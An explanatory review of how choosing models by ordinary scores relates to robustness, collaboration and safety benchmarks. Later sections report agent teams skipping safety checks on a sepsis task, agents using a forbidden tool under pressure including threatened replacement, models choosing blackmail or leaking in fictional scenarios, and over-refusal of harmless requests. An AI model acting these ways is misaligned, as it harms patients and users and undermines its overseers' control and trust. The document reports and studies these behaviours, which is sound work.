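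Teney and colleagues began with Camelyon17, retraining only the last layer of ten existing networks, each with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every group of 100 models built on the same network, those with slightly higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. To get a wider range of models, they also trained sets of 24 that had to rely on different features. In these sets, both accuracies rose together up to a point, after which ordinary accuracy kept rising and shifted accuracy fell.

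They then tried five more datasets:

| Task | What changed | Relationship between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Sort research abstracts by subject | Time period | Clearly inverse |
| Recognize two types of birds | Usual backgrounds swapped | Inverse |
| Detect toxic comments | Link between topic and toxicity | Inverse with full fine-tuning, barely so when only the last layer was trained |
| Classify yearbook portraits by sex | Time period | Mostly positive, slightly inverse among the best models |
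| Predict hospital readmission | Time period | Mostly positive |

The yearbook result matters for selection even though the effect was small, because developers choose from among the best models.

Teney and colleagues also proved that the conflict can arise in a very simple linear model. In its smallest version, a model predicts a number $y$ from a reliable clue $x$ and a shortcut $z$:

$$y=x+\varepsilon,\qquad z=y+\alpha\,\eta.$$

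Here $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent random noise with a variance of 1, and $\alpha$ sets how noisy the shortcut is. A model that uses only $x$ has an average squared error of 1 on any data. If $\alpha=1$ in training, a model that uses both clues learns to predict $(x+z)/2$, which halves its ordinary error to 0.5. On shifted data, its error is

$$\frac{1+\alpha^2}{4}.$$

At $\alpha^2=2$ the error is 0.75, so the shortcut still helps after a mild shift. Above $\alpha^2=3$ it does harm, and at $\alpha=3$ the error reaches 2.5. The shortcut can do harm by becoming unreliable while the model still gives it the same weight, even if it doesn't start pointing to wrong answers.

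Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the inverse pattern between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under changed conditions largely because of how researchers chose the models to compare. Many trained every model for the same fixed time. Others kept only the models with the highest ordinary accuracy, so they couldn't find out whether any of the discarded models were more robust. When Teney and colleagues kept only their models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. One study they criticize reported no relationship between the two accuracies, but all its methods had ordinary accuracy of 98 to 99%.

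The six datasets aren't evidence of how common the conflict is, because researchers use them specifically to study shifts, and the bird dataset's creators swapped the backgrounds on purpose. The trade-off isn't inevitable even on Camelyon17, where other teams have beaten Teney and colleagues' best results on both kinds of data by using more knowledge of the task.

Mislabeled training data can also reverse the positive correlation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the type of object shown. With correct labels, the two accuracies rose together. When the researchers corrupted each label with a probability of 50% and trained models until they reproduced every label, the correlation turned negative.

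To memorize a wrong label, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the right answer. Those details may do little harm while the data stay the same, but they mislead the model once the data change. In a simpler simulation, more training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data, because a larger dataset contained more wrong labels to memorize. Stopping training before the models had memorized everything kept the correlation between the two accuracies positive, though weaker than with clean labels. Few real datasets have as many wrong labels as the satellite images did, so this experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect usually is.

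These studies suggest what to expect from choosing the highest ordinary accuracy:

| Conditions | Usual pattern | Robustness of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Mild shift, or candidates that differ mainly in skill | Both accuracies rise together | Better than average |
| Several sets of features fit the ordinary data equally well | Similar scores, very different shifted accuracy | About average, but unpredictable |
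| A shortcut fails after the shift, and candidates differ mainly in how much they use it | Shifted accuracy falls as the score rises | Worse than average |
| Models have memorized many wrong labels and use shortcuts or irrelevant details | Shifted accuracy falls as the score rises | Worse than average |
| Extreme shift | Every candidate does badly | About the same as the others |

### Fine-tuned language models

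Recent work on language models has found both positive and inverse relationships between ordinary performance and robustness. During pretraining, ordinary performance seems a fairly good guide to robustness. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's ordinary loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the correct text, predicted its performance on shifted data better than measures of its internal structure did. The inverse relationship appears mainly in fine-tuning on worked examples.

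Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, followed models through fine-tuning on mathematics and then reinforcement learning. They also tested them on six benchmarks outside mathematics. The table gives the scores of Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters:

| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Average of six other tests | Instruction following | TruthfulQA | Safety |
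|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the other tests | 59.7 | 55.3 | 61.4 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| End of fine-tuning | 62.5 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 59.5 | 70.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.9 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 65.2 | 72.9 |

A developer who chose between the first two checkpoints by their mathematics scores would gain 2.8 points in mathematics and lose 4.2 on the other tests. Part of that loss may be due to chance, because the researchers picked the first checkpoint for its high scores on those same tests. A smaller Qwen model lost 4.4 points, although it improved on two of the six tests.

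The other benchmarks contain different tasks, so they measure forgetting as well as robustness. A card game is a cleaner test of robustness. The models learned to combine four cards to make 24, with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, and then had to play with those cards worth 11, 12 and 13. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an early draft by part of the same team, reports that a Llama model solved 17.5% of the changed games at its best checkpoint and 9.0% at the end of fine-tuning, while its accuracy under the original rules rose steadily.

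Whether a model seems robust can depend on which changed conditions it is tested under. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to click on the right part of a computer screen, using images of an imitation of Windows 11. Its accuracy rose from 70.0% to 82.1% on new images of that kind, but fell from 52.2% to 47.1% on screenshots of professional software. Its average score across three tests under changed conditions stayed almost the same.

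They also trained the model in eight other ways. Across the nine resulting versions, ordinary accuracy and average shifted accuracy have a correlation of −0.87, and the version with the highest ordinary accuracy has the lowest shifted accuracy. The correlation is about zero if one adds the original model, which did badly on both and wasn't a serious candidate. (Nine related versions are few, and the researchers reported each at the checkpoint where it did best on the shifted tests.)

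Reinforcement learning often does less damage than fine-tuning on examples. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the average on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised scores on both ordinary and shifted data, with the largest gains on shifted data.

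Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning generally restored the performance under changed conditions that later fine-tuning had lost, but it didn't exceed the early peak and worked only from a limited range of checkpoints. In the screen-clicking experiments, starting reinforcement learning from an early checkpoint instead of a late one raised accuracy under changed conditions by 1.2 to 2.0 points. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 3 points, so someone choosing by ordinary accuracy would have picked the late start every time.

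### Loss or accuracy as the checkpoint rule

Developers usually choose a checkpoint by its loss or its accuracy on validation data. In fine-tuning, accuracy is the better guide on ordinary questions. Chang and colleagues found this on both mathematics and commonsense questions, and on the latter, checkpoints chosen by accuracy scored 1.05 points higher than those chosen by loss. They also tested choosing the checkpoint that most often agrees with the most common answer among all the checkpoints, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. On mathematics, checkpoints chosen this way scored 0.85 points higher than those chosen by loss. A developer could use this method on unlabeled questions from a new setting, though it would fail if most checkpoints shared the same shortcut.

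The two usual rules for choosing a checkpoint, highest accuracy and lowest loss, can stop training at different times. In *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), models pretrained on one language reached their highest accuracy after the checkpoint with the lowest loss in 84% of cases. Choosing by loss would therefore usually keep an earlier checkpoint, which could help if accuracy under changed conditions peaks early.

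Selecting checkpoints by either loss or accuracy wouldn't have protected robustness in the fine-tuning runs that Jin and colleagues studied. On ordinary data, loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising while accuracy on shifted data declined, so both rules favored late checkpoints. Neither Chang's study nor *Mix, Don't Tune* tested its rules on shifted data, so there is little basis for preferring one measure over the other for robustness.

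Measuring performance on shifted data is more promising than measuring it on ordinary data. In a draft study of a card game, loss under changed rules reached its lowest point after about 100 training steps and then rose above its starting level, while the ordinary loss showed no sign of this.

One shifted test may not be enough, however. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 96% on ordinary data, 86% on one shifted test and 50% on another, no better than guessing. After the researchers controlled for ordinary accuracy, checkpoints that did better on one shifted test did better on another in some models and worse in others. A developer who replaces the ordinary test with a single shifted one may therefore select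 for robustness to that change and lose robustness to another.

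## Working with people and with other models

Most tests of models under changed conditions don't include a partner, though users work alongside models and companies increasingly run several models as a team. Choosing the best solo performer makes teamwork worse, on average, only if solo skill and skill as a partner are negatively correlated among the candidate models. Poultry breeders found a negative correlation, while studies of people mostly suggest a positive one. AI researchers have mainly measured how much models' performance changes when they get a partner, which doesn't show whether the two skills are correlated.

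### Muir's hens

Laying hens that share a cage can peck one another to death. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried to solve this by selecting whole families for breeding instead of individual hens. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that each family shared a cage, and that annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year.

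Most of the extra eggs came from hens surviving longer. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days a year, while the laying rate rose from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 days. At the old laying rate, longer survival alone would have raised output to about 181 eggs per hen (348 × 0.52).

Selecting individuals from the same starting population had the opposite result. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that the resulting hens laid fewer eggs, pecked each other's feathers heavily and died more often, and concludes that individual and group productivity had a negative genetic correlation.

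The popular version of the story, in which Muir breeds from the best layer in each nine-hen cage until the hens turn murderous, is less reliable. It appears in Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), but Muir explains in the same article that breeders tested hens alone because they couldn't tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg. The published study of the hens' behavior, by Craig and Muir (1996), compared the family-selected line with an unselected control and a commercial strain, so the results of group selection are better documented than those of individual selection. According to Purdue Alumnus, a 2015 TED talk by Margaret Heffernan brought the hens to a wider audience.

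Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give the theory behind such reversals. In a group of $n$ animals, each has a heritable effect $D$ on its own performance and $S$ on that of each companion. Its total genetic contribution is

$$T=D+(n-1)\,S.$$

If companions are unrelated and the breeder selects on individual performance with intensity $i$, average performance changes each generation by

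$$\Delta=i\,\frac{\sigma_D^2+(n-1)\,\sigma_{DS}}{\sigma_P},$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of $D$, $\sigma_{DS}$ is the covariance of $D$ and $S$ (their correlation times both standard deviations), and $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation of measured performance.

Muir and colleagues estimated $\sigma_D^2$ at 24.6 and $\sigma_{DS}$ at −1.2 for the weight of quail in groups of 16, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.24. The numerator is 24.6 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6, so harm to companions cancels nearly three-quarters of the gain. At a correlation of about −0.32, this harm would cancel the entire gain. A weak negative correlation can cancel this much because each bird affects 15 others.

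In an earlier quail experiment, Muir estimated these effects from two generations of birds before selecting any. Six generations of selection on $D$ alone then raised mortality and slightly lowered weight, though the change in weight was not significant. Selection on $T$ raised weight and slightly reduced mortality. The negative correlation was therefore present in the original pool, because a correlation that existed only among the selected birds, as in Berkson's paradox, would not have made their descendants worse.

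The sign varies even within one species. Ellen and colleagues calculated how individual selection at an intensity of 1 would affect hens' survival, assuming unrelated cage mates. In crossbred hens, where $D$ and $S$ are negatively correlated, survival would fall by 8.1 days per generation. In purebred hens it would rise by 9.7 days. They found no consistent pattern across species, so a breeder has to measure the correlation in each population.

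### Talented people in teams

Research on human teams has focused on how much members' ability helps. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues published a study of 699 people working in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the researchers called a group's general ability across tasks its "collective intelligence". This correlated at 0.15 with members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions and shared the conversation evenly.

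Later researchers disagreed about how closely a group's collective intelligence is tied to its members' individual ability. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in 2017 and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed earlier data the same year and found little support for a single collective factor. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies and did find a single factor, which depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill. These researchers disagreed about how much ability helps, which is no reason to avoid able members. Ability also has a modest positive correlation with citizenship behavior at work.

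Ben Weidmann and David Deming separated the two skills more directly by randomly assigning each person to several teams. Some people consistently made their teams perform better than the members' individual skills predicted. These people scored higher on a test of reading emotions, but not on IQ. An employer hiring by IQ would therefore find them about as often as one picking at random.

The best-known evidence that talent can hurt a team comes from sport. In 2014 Roderick Swaab and colleagues reported that soccer and basketball teams improved as their share of top players rose, then got worse when that share became very high. They found no such decline in baseball, where players depend less on one another. But Bartosz Gula and colleagues reexamined the basketball result in 2021 and found no point at which more talent lowered performance.

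The disagreement is partly about the quadratic curve that Swaab and colleagues used, which can turn down even when the data only level off. Suppose wins rise steadily until half a team's players are stars and then stay flat. If teams are spread evenly from 0 to 100% stars, the best-fitting quadratic peaks at 77% and then falls, even though adding stars never reduces wins in the data.

### People working with AI

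In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) distinguished people's ability to solve problems alone from their ability to solve them with AI. They analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two models. Alone, people got 55.5% right, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71% and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. People's accuracy rose by an estimated 24 points when they worked with GPT-4o and 16 points when they worked with Llama.

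The gap between the two models shrank from 32 points when they worked alone to about six with a human partner. A buyer who looked only at solo scores would have greatly overestimated what the better model adds to joint work. That buyer would still have picked the model with the higher joint score, though the uncertainty ranges of the estimated gains overlapped. Two models are too few to show how solo and joint performance are related in general.

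The data are more informative about people. Their solo ability and their ability with AI had a correlation of 0.34, or 0.64 among those who answered six solo questions instead of three. If both abilities follow bell curves, the person who does best alone in a group of 20 would be about 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations above average when working with AI. That person would usually work well with the model, but someone else in the group would often do better with it.

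Looking at gains instead of results gives the opposite impression, because the people who were best alone gained least from the AI. If $A$ is ability alone, $J$ is joint ability and $r$ is their correlation, the covariance between the gain and solo ability is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(J-A,\,A)=r\,\sigma_J\,\sigma_A-\sigma_A^2.$$

The correlation between solo ability and the gain from working with the AI is negative whenever $r\,\sigma_J$ is smaller than $\sigma_A$, where $r$ is the correlation between solo and joint ability and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_J$ are their standard deviations. With the published variances of 1.39 for solo ability and 0.58 for joint ability, and $r=0.34$, it is about −0.79. People with higher solo ability had less room to improve on these questions, but they still tended to do better with the AI than others did.

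People whose prompts took account of what the model knew and needed also did better when working with it, but not significantly better when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann relate this to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and intend. They measured it by having AI models rate the prompts, so the measure may partly reflect skill at writing prompts. The form of collaboration mattered too. In a separate dataset, people who received fixed AI advice they couldn't discuss did worse than people without advice on every question the AI got wrong.

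### Models working with copies of themselves

Pairing a model with a copy of itself tests collaboration between partners of equal skill. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models this way on small text-based mazes. Each partner saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two had to share information and agree on every move. For comparison, a single model solved the mazes alone, using either the full map or the two partial maps.

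About half the models solved nearly every maze alone when they had the full map, but almost all did worse in pairs. Some failures were basic. In one, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row.

The best solo model can still be a good partner even if its score drops the most in pairs. Suppose four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 alone and 50, 55, 60 and 65 in pairs. The model with the highest solo score has the largest drop but also the highest score in pairs. In the maze experiment, larger models and models that reason at length before answering generally collaborated better, although Grok 3 and Kimi K2 did worse in pairs than the smaller Grok 3 mini. So many models scored near the maximum alone that solo scores were little help in ranking them as partners.

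Small models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them) seemed to lose the most performance when working with others. A developer who tested such a model only on solo tasks could miss this loss. But the loss would come from training, and choosing another checkpoint by solo score might not reverse it at all.

Performance also depended on the partner and on who spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, on a scale where a solved maze counts as 1. o3 set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing information when it began, but partly copied its partner's looser style when it went second. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the performance of a pair of weaker models.

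Some models worked better with others from their own family, so testing a model with copies of itself may overstate how well it works with unrelated models. Pig breeders had a similar problem. In the Prosocial World interview, Muir recalls that one company used group selection to breed peaceful pigs, but new owners dropped them because other pigs beat them up when the two kinds were mixed.

A newer experiment suggests that models released after 2025 still have difficulty collaborating. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of mazes when it had the whole map, but agents that passed each other unrestricted messages solved almost none. Agents did better when they exchanged probabilities.

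### Why teams of agents checked less

Collaboration can also change how carefully models behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Each treatment cost $4,000 and each discharge cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

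The basic team had a manager that divided the work among eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. In a separate task, the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting views. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second. The table shows how the teams' average scores differed from those of single agents:

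| Model | Sepsis task, points | News task, points |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest drop in safety from single agents to teams on one task and the smallest on the other. On the sepsis test, its teams' programs missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases than its single agents' programs did. Choosing the most capable model therefore had no consistent effect on the size of the drop. A model can also have a large drop because it is unusually safe alone, so a buyer choosing a model for a team needs to compare the teams' own safety scores.

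Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice harm, and to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap shrank to four points after the researchers accounted for testing, noticing harm and attempting repairs. This suggests that these behaviors caused much of the gap but doesn't prove it, partly because the AI that labeled them had access to each run's outcome. The same behaviors explained the difference less well in the news task.

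Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility didn't close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead restored checking, while the specification seems to have made the agents' decisions more cautious without making them check more.

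Together, the two measures brought teams back to about the single-agent level on the sepsis task. They did nearly as well on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, whose teams stayed eight points below that level. A similar arrangement also worked best for teams of Opus 4.1 agents writing consulting proposals. An operator can therefore fix much of this weakness by reorganizing the team instead of replacing the model, at least with the Claude models tested.

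## Capability and safety scores across released models

Researchers have tested dozens of released models for both capability and safety. Models that score higher on one capability test mostly score higher on others. Safety scores rise with capability only on some tests and in some groups of models, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is either the safest or the most dangerous.

### The general factor and "Claudiness"

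A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks in different subjects agreed almost as closely as benchmarks in the same subject. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people, whose scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained the correlations.

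Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* first finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum captures about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights. A typical benchmark therefore has a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$ with the sum.

A second, much weaker component was only borderline significant. Its weights were positive for tests of office work and computer use, and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst first read it as skill at agent tasks combined with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics, but a colleague who saw the list said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

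*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a stronger general factor, which explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. The share depends heavily on the sample. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that it fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived, but the second figure rests on four models. A wide range of release dates also inflates the share, because newer models generally score higher on all benchmarks.

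Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

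In a deep world, the top scorer is probably also good at untested tasks, but in a contingent world, an untested trait improves only if someone happens to work on it. High correlations among tested traits are no evidence there that anyone has. Even the deep interpretation applies only to what a model can do, and a very capable model could still use its ability to deceive people.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and checking whether its scores correlate with scores on other benchmarks. This is hard to do properly because outsiders rarely know what developers trained a model on. Safety tests are a rough substitute where developers have focused less on safety than on capability.

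### Which safety tests track capability

In *Safetywashing*, the first large study of this kind, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ability tests, using the same method as Epoch AI. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, counting correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

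About half the safety benchmarks had a high correlation with capability, according to the team's summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*:

| Correlation with capability | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| High | Human preference, truthfulness, supervision of hard tasks, resistance to fixed adversarial inputs |
| Low | Bias, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, calibration by most measures |
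| Negative | Avoiding sycophancy, lacking knowledge useful for weapons |

MT-Bench, which grades conversations by how well people would like them, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. That is higher than the average correlation between two capability tests. People prefer competent answers, so a developer could raise this score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on alignment, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

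A high correlation is therefore reassuring only if the test measures conduct. A negative correlation can mislead too. The weapons test treats dangerous knowledge as a lack of safety, so a model that knows more biology will tend to score worse, whatever it does with that knowledge. Sycophancy is conduct, so its negative correlation was a real warning about the models of the time. The team expected this correlation to rise in stronger models, as the truthfulness correlation had.

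Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments were a poor way to predict which safety traits would follow capability. They recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that safety researchers concentrate on traits where that correlation is low or negative. Someone choosing a model could also concentrate on tests of these traits, because choosing by capability scores does not select for them. Safety tests that track capability add little to a comparison of those scores.

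### Using a tool the model knows is forbidden

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to separate what models would do from what they can do. They gave an agent a task and two tools, either of which was supposed to complete it. The instructions forbade one tool and described the harm it would cause. The other tool was safe but always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about pressures such as a deadline, lost revenue or its own replacement. The scenarios covered computer security, biology, chemistry and attempts by an AI to copy itself or gain resources.

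On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 19% of scenarios before any pressure and in 47% once they received messages pressuring them. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Sehwag and colleagues report a correlation of about +0.10 between a model's leaderboard rating and its safety, and conclude that the two are largely unrelated. Their chart caption, however, gives +0.10 as the correlation with use of the forbidden tool, which would make the correlation with safety negative. With 12 models, the 95% interval around +0.10 runs from about −0.50 to +0.64, so the data are compatible with a substantial relationship in either direction.

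When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they could use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios, so more knowledge of the rules would hardly have helped. The models also relied on superficial cues. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

The experiment shows what agents do when they can finish a job only by breaking a rule. Agents may not face that situation often, and a model that behaves badly in it could still behave well on ordinary tasks.

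### An audit whose correlations changed as it grew

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether a developer can rely on one safety benchmark when choosing a model for an agent. They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured each model's knowledge with the MMLU and GPQA tests. They also measured success at retail tasks, resistance to jailbreaks, and how often a model avoided blackmail and leaking information in fictional scenarios. In July 2026 they added newer models and repeated two of these comparisons.

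| Rank correlation of knowledge with | Models from 2024–25 | With newer models added |
|---|---|---|
| Success at retail tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

In the original panel, more knowledgeable models were better at their tasks but tended to choose blackmail or leaking more often. If these rank correlations are treated as ordinary ones, the shift formula gives an expected score for the most knowledgeable of the 21 models about 0.8 standard deviations below average on avoiding blackmail and leaking. In the larger panel, the expected loss is less than half as large. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was +0.07.

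The 95% intervals for the original panel (−0.85 to +0.09) and the larger one (−0.54 to +0.22) both include zero, as does the interval for the change, so these results do not establish that the problem existed in 2025 and has since gone away. The scenarios are also a coarse measure, because a model's behavior in the blackmail half only moderately predicted its behavior in the leaking half.

Two of the safety benchmarks showed most clearly how a small panel of models can mislead. R-Judge asks a model to tell safe from unsafe behavior in records of what agents did. AgentHarm gives the model harmful tasks and scores how much of them it completes. Among 18 models, the correlation between recognizing harmless records and doing well on AgentHarm was +0.02. Among the first seven, it was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety.

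A misleading correlation like this can easily arise by chance among seven models. If two scores are unrelated, a sample of seven still gives a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other about a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues found the same rate when they drew random groups of seven from their 18 models. Favorable correlations can also disappear as more models are added. Recognition of harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20.

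The scoring rule can also create or hide a correlation. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}=\frac{2\times0.527}{1.527}\approx0.69,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of records that really are unsafe. That beats five of the 21 models, all of which at least tried to tell the records apart. MMLU scores had a correlation of +0.76 with F1 but only the +0.16 with recognition of harmless records, although both come from the same answers to the same test.

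AgentHarm has a different weakness in that it counts failed attempts at harmful tasks as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the ability to complete them. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models and was one of the weakest on GPQA. A test like this could show a negative correlation between capability and safety even if every model attempted harmful tasks equally often.

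*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on the questions from five safety benchmarks and graded every answer by each benchmark's rules. Changing the grading rules moved a model's rate of unsafe answers more than changing the questions did, with typical standard deviations of 16 and 10 percentage points respectively. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but models in the middle moved a lot, one of them by nine places. Buyers are most likely to need a safety test to choose between these middle models, whose ranking depends most on which benchmark's grading rules are used.

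### Different developers at the same capability

Models with similar knowledge scores can have very different safety scores. In the audit, OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had about the same knowledge score, but for avoiding blackmail and leaks o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety scores for knowledge and compared seven developers that each had at least three models. Differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% in resisting jailbreaks.

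They also calculated the correlation between knowledge and safety within each developer's own range:

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |

These average −0.14 and +0.26, but the averages hide differences between developers. The individual figures are very uncertain. Even if knowledge and conduct were unrelated, four models would rank in exactly opposite order on the two one time in 24, and there are several small groups in which that could happen.

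The PropensityBench results have a similar pattern. Google's three models used the forbidden tool in 68 to 79% of scenarios, and OpenAI's four used it in 10 to 46%, so any OpenAI model would have been a safer choice on this test than any Google model. Among OpenAI's models, the newer reasoning models used the tool less often than GPT-4o, which is consistent with the positive correlations in the audit.

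This doesn't prove that a developer's methods caused the difference, since MMLU and GPQA don't measure every ability that matters to an agent, but it fits the results of *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which tested 121 models on safety, security and privacy. Among Qwen3.5 models, the overall score rose from 59.0 to 73.4 between 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, but by only about three more points up to 27 billion. The paper concludes that beyond roughly 4 billion parameters, how a developer trains a model for safety matters more than the model's size.

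In the most striking example, distillation from DeepSeek-R1 cut a model's resistance to misleading changes in wording from 56.9 points to 2.6. A buyer drawn to such a model by its reasoning scores would not see this drop.

### Resisting attacks and refusing harmless requests

Deniz and colleagues also found that models better at resisting jailbreaks refused more harmless requests. This is the best evidence of a real conflict, though between two kinds of good behavior rather than between capability and safety. The correlation between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests was −0.39 (95% interval −0.54 to −0.20). The correlation was weaker, −0.22, for ordinary safety tests, which don't disguise the harmful request. Claude 3.5 had the highest score on those tests, 99.3, and refused about one harmless request in three.

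A simple example shows why refusing more harmful requests can mean refusing more harmless ones, and when it doesn't have to. Suppose an AI model scores each request for danger. Scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, and the harmful average is two standard deviations higher. If the model refuses everything above the midpoint between the averages, it refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold until it refuses 93% of harmful requests makes it refuse 31% of harmless ones too. But if the model distinguishes the two groups better, so that their averages are three standard deviations apart, it can refuse 93% of harmful requests and only 7% of harmless ones.

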